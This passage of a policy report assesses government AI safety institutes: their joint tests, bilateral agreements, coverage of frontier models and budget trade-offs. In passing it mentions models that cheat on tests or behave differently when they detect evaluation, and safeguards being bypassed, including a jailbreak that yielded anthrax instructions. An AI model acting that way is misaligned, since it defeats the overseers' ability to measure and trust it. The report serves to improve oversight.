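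The testers also found faults in the tests. On the larger set of tasks, a keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or failed connections in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models' scores may therefore have been too low, although the models could still have solved the affected tasks another way.

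The participants treated the exercise as a study of method and didn't name the models. This made it easier for nine governments to work together, but it prevented a company or hospital from using the results to choose a safer model.

### How smaller institutes have specialised

Members have taken on different parts of the work, although the network hasn't published a formal division of tasks.

| Country | In the agent exercise | Other work |
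|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the fraud and leakage tests; analysed the Hindi results | Advice on testing complete AI systems |
| Canada | Translated and analysed the Farsi tasks; helped analyse the hacking results | Advice on what testers should disclose |
| Japan | Judged Japanese results; checked English ones | Assessment of the attack code GLM-5.3 can write |
| South Korea | Studied temperature and model size; helped analyse the hacking results | Hosted the July 2026 meeting |
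| Australia | Ran hacking tests; checked English results | New agreement with the UK institute |

Singapore has the clearest speciality. It coordinated the work in all nine languages. Its advice on complete systems also addresses how people use AI, which tests of models alone can miss. Japan's assessment of GLM-5.3 is closer to the work of the larger institutes.

South Korea's contribution shows how a small team can add to a larger project. The team ran the closed model five times at each of 11 temperature settings and found that temperature had no significant effect on how safely the model behaved. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception it couldn't fully explain. Experiments like these need some computing and careful work, but they don't require secret information or unreleased models.

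A country can contribute before it has an institute. Australia ran some of the hacking tests in 2025 but was still setting up its institute in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise and the tools to go with them. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the cybersecurity results without running the tests.

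### Agreements between two governments

The network's ten members have to agree on common methods, while two governments can more easily share confidential results or test a particular model together.

| Partners | Date | What they agreed or did | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US | April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research and staff exchanges | Agreed to share it |
| UK and Australia | May 2026 | Shared information, joint research and possible staff exchanges | Not mentioned |
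| UK and Germany | June 2026 | Shared testing methods and exchanges of expertise | Not mentioned |
| UK and US | July 2026 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Not needed |
| UK and Canada | October 2026 | Shared information; possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests | Not mentioned |

The 2024 agreement between the UK and the US went furthest. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the two institutes would "work seamlessly with each other". Later that year, the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

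Their assessment of Kimi K3 was different because the Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had already released the model online. The two bodies published their findings a week later, on 23 July 2026. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

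They also tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. CAISI (2026) also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

The assessment was narrow. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single test. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. The result was still good enough to warn defenders that a model capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks would soon be free to download.

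A former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from the UK institute. The former official recalls that the US center tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. A partner that can publish without their approval may help prevent such delays.

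Australia's agreement with the UK gives it a way to build up its new institute. Staff exchanges could help more than written guidance, since much of the skill in testing is noticing when a model has cheated or a tool has broken. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two institutes will also track how AI could be used to carry out cyberattacks and to defend against them.

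Germany has less freedom to make such agreements because it belongs to the EU. The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, acknowledges the powers that EU law gives the AI Office. The German institute started with staff from Germany's cybersecurity agency and its network regulator, which both have enforcement powers. A developer might therefore worry that anything it shared in confidence could lead to an investigation. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could give these agencies only general findings that don't concern a particular developer.

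### When a second test is worth the money

If two institutes run the same test on the same model, both pay for computing and staff time. The extra expense is worthwhile if the second test uncovers a mistake in an important result, but the second institute usually doesn't have to repeat everything.

The 78-task hacking test priced earlier costs about $46,000 in computing and reading time. If eight of its tasks contain a fault like the wrong file name, a second institute that repeats 20 randomly chosen tasks, for about $12,000, has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the faulty ones. If only two tasks are faulty, the chance falls to 45 percent.

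If two institutes use the same files, a faulty task may give both the same false failure without either noticing the fault, so someone still has to read what the model did. Institutes can catch other errors by using different tasks to measure the same ability. Similar results from two different tests are stronger evidence than one test run twice. The British and American bodies used different tasks to measure GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and both found that it trailed the best closed models by about the same amount.

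A joint test saves money but doesn't provide this check. The Kimi K3 assessment gives one set of results and doesn't say which body ran which test, or whether either repeated the other's work. That was reasonable for a quick warning. But before a government restricts a model or orders expensive repairs based on such a result, it would be sensible for another institute to repeat part of the test.

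### What can stop the exchange

The most serious obstacle is that the US government can influence who tests American models. Its June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary government preview of the most powerful models before any other partner sees them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. That month the government also imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

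The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to get Mythos 5 and began testing it only in September, by which time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners. The UK institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the UK institute loses access to a model, any country that relies on its results goes without them too.

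Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thinks the UK can't base its AI strategy on the institute for more than another two years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than the American one. If Brundage is right, keeping models from the UK also deprives the United States of some of the best available testing. Narayan was confident about access after the White House changed its mind in October, but said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

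Classified material limits sharing even between friendly governments. The threshold for the American preview is secret, so a foreign institute can't check whether its own tests would single out the same models. A partial solution is to follow Canada's advice on disclosure and explain a test's purpose and method but withhold the dangerous details. An ally could then judge whether the test was sound but couldn't repeat it exactly.

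Different test settings can make two institutes appear to disagree when they don't. A larger token budget alone can make the same model look much more capable. Institutes therefore need to share their token budgets, prompts and tools along with their scores. Sharing the full records of a few attempts would also help a partner see whether a low score came from the model or from a broken test.

A policy change in a partner country can interrupt cooperation without ending any agreement. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the US center to pause its public reports, but it remained in the network. In August, Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, complained that the center was no longer publishing some of its results. An institute that had planned to use those results would have had to find another source or run the tests itself.

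In April 2026 the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries can share staff, methods and warnings, but they can't guarantee one another access to unreleased American models.

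Institutes could divide up the testing of open-weight models. If one institute ran the main hacking tests on each new release and another repeated a quarter of the tasks, every institute would get a checked result for much less than it would cost to test the model alone. They wouldn't need a company's permission, but at least one would need enough computing power to run the largest models. They would also have to agree in advance who tests which model, so that results arrive in time to warn defenders.

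## What coverage the institutes have achieved

An institute's coverage depends on how many of the relevant models it examines, which risks it looks for and how early it gets access. Its test results also have to change something, such as a developer's safeguards or a government's decision. The UK institute has the strongest public record on all of these, although it lost early access to several models in autumn 2026. The US center has done a lot of testing for its size but has had much less influence.

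### How many models

The UK institute began testing in November 2023. According to Beaumont, it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, a little over one a month. The 2026 total has to be counted from individual results. The institute has published findings on some models released that year and developers have credited it with testing others, at least 13 in all.

| Developer | Models from 2026 with known UK findings |
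|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5 |
| Chinese developers | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |

That is again a little over one a month. The Star reports that the institute keeps a lot of its research private, so the true number is probably higher. The list has no Google model, for example, although the institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of Google's Gemini.

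The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This number isn't directly comparable with the British one because the center may evaluate the same model several times, before and after release or for different risks. Only a few of the evaluations have led to public reports.

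NIST announced the total along with new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 and had since renegotiated them. Meta and Amazon weren't among the five companies. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website. Transformer says the department gave no explanation, so it's unclear whether the agreements had changed.

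### What share of releases

Dividing the number of models tested by the number of notable releases gives a rough coverage rate, but it depends heavily on which releases count as notable.

| Releases counted | Number | UK institute examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, November 2023 to December 2025, assuming two a month | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| The same, assuming four a month | 100 | 30 | 30% |
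| Prominent OpenAI and Anthropic models, January to September 2026 | 14 | at least 8 | 57% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models from around September 2026, tested before release | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The first two rows use assumed release rates, because developers don't agree on what counts as a new model. Both probably overstate the share. The period covers 25 months, but the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes models released as early as 2022, so some of the 30 models were already old when the institute tested them.

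The 14 models in the third row are the eight from OpenAI and Anthropic listed above that came out by September, plus Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute may have tested some of these six privately, which would raise the share, but a full list of releases would include more minor versions, which would lower it.

The UK institute has probably examined between a third and 60 percent of notable models, and a larger share of the strongest ones. That is respectable for a body that can't demand access. Coverage is much worse in the last row, which shows the tests that matter most for closed models.

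Coverage of open-weight models looks better. Between them, the UK and US bodies have published results for all five leading Chinese models of 2026 discussed so far: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither seems to have published a test of Amazon's Ergo, so including it makes the count five out of six. This small sample overstates the institutes' coverage, because some of these models are well known partly through their reports.

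### Which risks

The UK institute tests models for hacking skills, chemical and biological knowledge, the ability to work without supervision, loss of control, weak safeguards and effects on society. It doesn't use every method in every field, so a count of 30 models tested doesn't mean that each was tested in full.

Some of the biology work has gone well beyond exam questions. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. A government can learn more about the danger from a study like this than from a high score on exam questions, but it requires recruiting participants and takes months, so an institute can't repeat it for every release.

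The institute's public output has been narrower in 2026. Of that year's posts on AISI's blog up to 26 October, all those that name a tested model in the title or summary are about hacking or unauthorised actions by agents. The institute has still been testing chatbots for biological risk, since The Star describes its staff tricking one into giving instructions for making anthrax that spring. It has good reason not to publish such results in detail, but outsiders who can check its coverage of hacking mostly have to trust it on biology.

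Even in hacking, the institute is running out of tests that are hard enough. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult simulated network the institute has built. The institute could test every new model on that network and still not learn how far the best ones have advanced.

### The Mythos episode

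The release of Claude Mythos tested all three of the institutes' activities at once. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

The institute published its findings six days later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up when hacking ability was already improving rapidly. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, according to a summary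 by the blog AppSec Adventures (2026).

These numbers were valuable because few people outside Anthropic's chosen partners could check what the company said about its own model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. The UK institute was able to test both models and found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. Both sides were therefore partly right, since Mythos Preview was a real advance but a competitor matched much of it within weeks.

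The US government was less prepared. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force in the days after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by 16 April the White House was negotiating with Anthropic to use the model across the federal government, while other efforts were under way to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk.

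Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity agency CISA still didn't have access to Mythos on 21 April, although some other government agencies were already using it. CISA could learn from the public British findings that the model could attack a network, but it couldn't use the model to look for flaws in the systems it helps to protect.

Access alone didn't solve the problem either. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA lacked parameters for using the model. Federal technology leaders had also complained privately that the Office of the National Cyber Director hadn't adequately briefed them on using it to find vulnerabilities.

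In mid-May, the UK institute reported that a later version of Claude Mythos had completed the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as in April, and the attack on the second simulated network in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An official still relying on the April findings five weeks later would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

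Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and that month the US government imposed the export restrictions that cut foreign users off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department, which contains the US center, formally made the decision, but according to Transformer it resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks.

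The center played only a small part. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome. It also cites a Politico list of seven officials who joined discussions during the White House's initial response to Mythos, none of them from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

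Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. By July the UK institute was using Mythos 5 in its hacking tests, including the ones that went wrong. According to Transformer, the center had just as small a role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

This account relies on reporting about private discussions, and the government hasn't published its reasons, so secret test results may have mattered more than Transformer's sources knew. But if the account is right, the center's problem in June was that the people making the decision didn't depend on its findings, even though it had tested the model in time.

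### How early the institutes get in

The British institute's success in April depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, which it did not have in September. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to the institute. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

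On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly, the institute didn't get early access to these three either, because of the White House's request. It therefore seems to have had only one of the five models in the last row of the coverage table, GPT-6 Astra, before release. The administration dropped its request in October, so September's coverage was unusually low.

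Testing shortly before release still comes late in a model's development. As GovAI points out, most outside evaluations haven't included access to developers' live internal systems. This makes it hard to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough. The UK institute's attacks on companies' internal monitoring systems go further than most evaluations, but it has no comparable insight into how models are trained.

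*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators in general often have little time and limited information, which weakens their results. Most can only send requests to a model and read its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes have involved deeper access, for instance to a model's written reasoning. It also warns that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access they need to reassess the risks. A model can therefore count as tested even when customers are using a version that no institute has seen.

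### Who gets the credit

Developers usually describe a new model's tests and known risks in a document called a system card. These cards, and developers' other accounts of their work with the institutes, offer a rough check on what each institute contributed.

| Model or product | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Early access, including for cyber and chemical tests | Early access for cyber and biological tests |
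| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | More than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that allowed an account takeover |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Several vulnerabilities | None credited |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | Several vulnerabilities | None credited |

The first row comes from OpenAI's survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), and the last two come from Transformer. In 2025 the companies credited both the British and American institutes with substantial work. A year later, two important system cards listed weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American one.

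Two documents are a small sample, and system cards vary widely in how they describe outside testers. The American agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and a company might be unable to mention the results. The center may therefore have done more than the cards show. Still, the change from 2025 fits the rest of the record, in which the center kept testing models with less and less visible effect.

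### Did anyone act on the results?

OpenAI and Anthropic repaired many of the weaknesses that the two bodies reported in 2025. For certain kinds of malicious request, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of a model released six months earlier. Safeguards have improved in some areas, although it's hard to say how much of this is due to the institute. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

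*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a much broader study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, had less encouraging results. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, universities and other evaluators, and identified 179 that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, it found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response.

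Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of warnings for which the study found no response. It counted a response only if the company described the change publicly and linked it to the finding, so it missed unannounced fixes. It also drew on published reports, which leaves out confidential ones like those the UK institute sent to OpenAI before GPT-5. And it combined government institutes with evaluators that companies may find easier to ignore. The study does establish that outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone fixed the problem.

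Governments visibly acted on the findings even less often. The study found signs of policy use for 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, or 19 percent, and only one of those 40 led to a binding measure.

### Leadership and independence in the United States

The US center lost influence during a year of unstable leadership. Collin Burns was director for four days in April 2026, and Fall held the post for a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director, according to ABC News. Neither appointed director had much time to build relationships with the officials who decided on Mythos.

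The testing seems to have held up better. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was continuing its tests and research as before, and it still had respected specialists such as Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The center now has an informal reporting line to the White House, which emerged in the autumn and might get it the attention it lacked in June. Critics fear that officials will instead use the line to soften findings. Outsiders would struggle to notice if that happened, because the halt on publication seems to have ended most reports on American models.

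The administration's testing framework was finalised in August 2026 and was still secret in September. That month the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for them, but blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Nobody outside the process can say how many models the government has tested under the framework or what happened to any that did badly, so estimates of American coverage can't include these tests.

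### The EU AI Office and a smaller institute

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers but has so far shown less testing. From August to November 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people and its known enforcement consisted of requests for information. There was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, a fine or an order to withdraw a model. The office has some practical experience from the hacking tests in the 2025 joint exercise.

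By requesting documents, a small team can reach many companies at once, and the office may learn things about their safety practices that the UK institute never sees. But a document can describe only weaknesses the company already knows about. To find others, the office would have to test models itself or rely on outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term.

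Four months is too short to judge a regulator firmly. For comparison, by February 2024, three months after its creation, the UK institute had begun testing models before their release. But it could work with whichever companies invited it in, without first building a case that might have to stand up in court.

Japan's institute has provided coverage on a smaller scale. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 covered one model and one risk, the model's ability to write attack code. The assessment appeared on 30 October, six weeks after the US center had published its own. Anyone could have downloaded the model by then, so the assessment added little as an early warning. Its main contribution was the comparison with the previous GLM model. It also gave Japanese companies and agencies a domestic source they could put questions to. It isn't known whether any of them changed their defences as a result.

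### What more money would fix

Stan repeats Bloomberg's description of the UK institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, yet the institute still lost early access in September. A rough calculation suggests that money was rarely the reason it missed a leading model. Six of the 14 prominent models in the coverage table have no known UK findings. Testing all six would take about 17 team-weeks, at the average of 2.8 team-weeks per model from the earlier example. With five-person teams, that would cost around $650,000 at IFP's rate, less than 1 percent of the institute's annual budget.

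Companies reportedly withheld four of the six from AISI before release. AISI could have bought access to some of these afterwards, like any customer, but for much of September it was still rebuilding its security after the July testing incident. More money might have shortened that work a little, but it wouldn't have changed the White House's request.

| Gap | Would more money help? | What else it would take |
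|---|---|---|
| The strongest models beat the hardest hacking test | Yes, by paying for harder tests | Specialists willing to work for government pay |
| The US center has few staff | Yes | A permanent director |
| The AI Office has no public evaluations of its own | Yes, with more evaluators | A decision to use its powers |
| Nobody confirms that developers' repairs work | Partly, by paying for second tests | A duty on developers to respond |
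| Companies withhold models before release | No | A legal right of access, or agreements that survive a change of policy |
| Institutes can't see training or internal use | Very little | Access to developers' internal systems |
| CISA went without Mythos for weeks | No | A plan for which agencies receive a dangerous model first |
| Officials decide without the center's findings | Very little | A formal role for the center in those decisions |

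Funding matters most for the United States and the EU. The US center could put extra staff to work immediately because it already has agreements with five developers and a reputation for good technical work. The EU's AI Office has the authority that other institutes want, but its 36 people can't examine many models in depth.

Gaps in access and gaps in authority need different remedies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which control the terms whether they invite a tester or pay for one. If a company ends an institute's access, the institute has no right of appeal.

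Some lawmakers have started to replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Transformer describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the US center license such auditors and would authorise $100 million a year for it. Developers would have to retain a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The bill is unlikely to pass this Congress.

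## Setting the split

To divide its budget, an institute needs to estimate what its findings are worth as well as what each activity costs, because an expensive activity may prevent a disaster when a cheap one would achieve nothing. A simple rule is to multiply the harm a finding could avert by the chance that the finding arrives in time and by the chance that someone then acts on it.

Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, a weakness in an unreleased model could cause $50 million of harm. If the institute has an 80 percent chance of finding it before release and the developer has a 60 percent chance of repairing it, looking for it is worth an expected $24 million. In the second, an open-weight model's hacking ability could cause $200 million of harm. If a warning has a 50 percent chance of reaching infrastructure operators in time, and they have a 10 percent chance of acting on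 it, the warning is worth only $10 million. Clearer instructions that doubled the operators' chance of acting would add $10 million with no extra testing.

### Where the next dollar should go

The institute should keep moving money to the activity where the next dollar would avert the most harm. The split is best when the last dollar spent on each activity averts the same amount of harm.

Comparing activities dollar by dollar can mislead when they have fixed costs. The first few million dollars spent on pre-deployment testing may buy half a secure facility and some unfinished tests, which avert no harm, so the comparison would never favour starting. The institute therefore also has to compare its best split with testing to its best split without it, and drop testing if the split without it averts more harm. The same applies to monitoring and information sharing.

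Beyond the fixed cost, each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical reason. It ranks dangers from 0 to 10 and estimates how dangerous a model is by the highest level that any test detects. If a model at level *y* has passed an alarm threshold *y*₀, and the tests detect danger at a constant rate *r*, the chance that all of them miss the crossing is e^(−*r*(*y* − *y*₀)). Each equal increase in *r* lowers that chance by less than the one before. In one illustration, quadrupling the detection rate cut the average delay before testers noticed the crossing from 1.5 steps of AI progress to 0.5.

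How far up the scale the tests reach also matters. When a lack of harder tests cut the detection rate to 0.1 just above the threshold, the weaker set of tests missed the crossing 40 percent of the time instead of just under 10 percent. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Their calculation assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale, so it supports the general shape of the curve more than any particular number.

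### A worked example

Suppose that spending *x* million dollars a year on an activity produces this much value:

*W* × (1 − e^(−(*x* − *F*)/*k*))

*W* is the most the activity could achieve, after allowing for the chances that findings arrive in time and that someone acts on them. *F* is the fixed cost, and spending less than that produces no value. *k* sets how quickly returns diminish, with each further *k* million dollars closing about 63 percent of the remaining gap to *W*. All the numbers below are invented.

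| Activity | *W* | *F* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Sharing | 30 | 1 | 2 |

Testing could achieve the most, but it costs the most to start and improves slowly as spending rises. The value of the next million dollars in any activity is roughly (*W*/*k*) × e^(−(*x* − *F*)/*k*). If this value equals λ in all three activities, each gets its fixed cost plus *k* × ln(*W*/(*k*λ)).

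With $15 million, the three fixed costs take $8 million and leave $7 million to divide:

10 ln(10/λ) + 4 ln(15/λ) + 2 ln(15/λ) = 7

This gives λ ≈ 7.5. Testing then produces a value of 25, monitoring 30 and sharing 15, for a total of 70. If the institute drops testing, it has $12 million left after fixed costs, which the same method splits into $8 million for monitoring and $4 million for sharing. Their values rise to 52 and 26, for a total of 78. The next table includes the fixed costs and rounds the amounts.

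| Budget and choice | Testing | Monitoring | Sharing | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15m, all three | $7.9m | $4.8m | $2.4m | 70 |
| $15m, no testing | 0 | $10m | $5m | 78 |
| $26m, all three | $14.7m | $7.5m | $3.8m | 130 |
| $26m, no testing | 0 | $17.3m | $8.7m | 88 |

An institute with $26 million that funds only monitoring and sharing would gain almost nothing by spending more on them, so testing is well worth its fixed cost. Testing becomes worth funding at a total budget of about $16.5 million, where the best budget for it jumps from nothing to $8.8 million and the budgets for monitoring and sharing fall by more than half. An institute that grows past this point should start testing at a useful scale, because building up by a few hundred thousand dollars a year would mean paying for years of testing that produces no findings.

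If developers were half as likely to act on test findings, *W* for testing would fall to 50 and the switch would rise to about $20.7 million. An even chance of losing all access to unreleased models would have the same effect. Both scenarios are realistic, because the Belfer Center seldom found a public response to serious warnings and Britain lost access suddenly.

### What the example leaves out

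The main omission is that the activities support each other. Tests built for unreleased models also work on public ones, so an institute that pays for testing may get the start of a monitoring programme for free. If we set monitoring's fixed cost to zero whenever the institute also does testing, the budget above which funding all three is better than dropping testing falls to just under $14 million. With $15 million, funding all three is then worth about 84, compared with 78 for dropping testing.

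The US center's recent budgets of $10 million to $15 million are close to this lower switch, so the formula can't be used to decide what the center should do. It does show that the center would need to find out how much of its testing work it can reuse and how often anyone acts on the results.

Sharing also depends on testing and monitoring. In the example, it could produce a value of up to 30 even if the institute did neither, which is possible only while other institutes keep publishing. The example also combines very different harms in a single number. A government that fears an engineered pandemic far more than a wave of data theft might give testing a much higher *W*, a judgement that no formula can replace.

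### Testing first

Rishi Sunak, the UK institute's founder, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) goes further, calling for the United States to vet every frontier model before release, as it does medicines, and block those that fail. Sexton would give the US center at least $100 million a year, whether it vetted the models itself or licensed private auditors to do so.

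Sexton's main evidence is how the government handled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Officials restricted the model after another company found a way around its safeguards and alerted them. Those officials hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such restriction. Systematic testing would at least have given officials a common basis for comparing the two models.

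The best evidence that testing works is that OpenAI fixed the biosecurity weaknesses the UK institute found in GPT-5. When a developer fixes a closed model, the fix protects against misuse by any user, which no public warning could do.

The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, favours a voluntary version. In May 2026, *Kicking the Tires* argued that the president's authority to compel vetting was unclear, but that existing law would allow a testing period for developers who agreed to it.

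Critics reply that passing a test proves less than it seems to. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind many safety arguments: that a model can't cause harm with an ability it doesn't show in a test, and that testers will see early signs of a dangerous ability before it arrives. Small token budgets undermine the first assumption, and sudden jumps in ability, like Mythos Preview's, undermine the second. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

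Others worry about delay. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Sexton accepts that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while frontier models appear every few months. Sexton also accepts that a White House could abuse a power to block releases.

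The most important counterargument for an institute dividing a budget is that it may lose access to models after paying the fixed costs. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers told members of Parliament in July 2026 that the country couldn't rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. Two months later, Britain lost early access to several models. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a British regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Until a regulator has those powers, testers should build tests that they could also run on public models.

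### Monitoring first

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that tests before release can't fully predict harm, because harm depends on how people use a system. They want governments to connect three kinds of information: which businesses build AI into their products, what people use those products for, and what goes wrong. For example, if usage data showed that companies across an economy relied on the same few systems to screen job applications, officials would know that one biased system could shut the same people out of many jobs.

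Some monitoring would be cheap. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a catalogue of publicly reported harms, then asking companies for figures such as the number of users, use by industry and how common web browsing is among AI applications. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies, an arrangement that could serve as a template.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for monitoring capabilities. It recommends that governments fund continuous evaluation as critical infrastructure, with lasting support instead of one-time grants, because the organisations that do it can't keep pace with developers. It also recommends using tests that become outdated at different rates, so that they don't all fail at once. However, its priorities also include secure testing before release.

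*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) criticises the institutes more sharply, arguing that none of them has a mandate to examine systems already in use, such as those that allocate welfare or assess risks to children. This is too strong a description of all their work. The UK institute has studied the tools that AI agents use and surveyed people's emotional reliance on AI, though neither project would reveal that a welfare system had wrongly refused someone money.

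Monitoring starts only after the public, including attackers, has the model. It also depends on data that companies and users expect to keep private, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no central record. An institute with a few dozen staff couldn't inspect every welfare office and hospital, and sector regulators know those places better.

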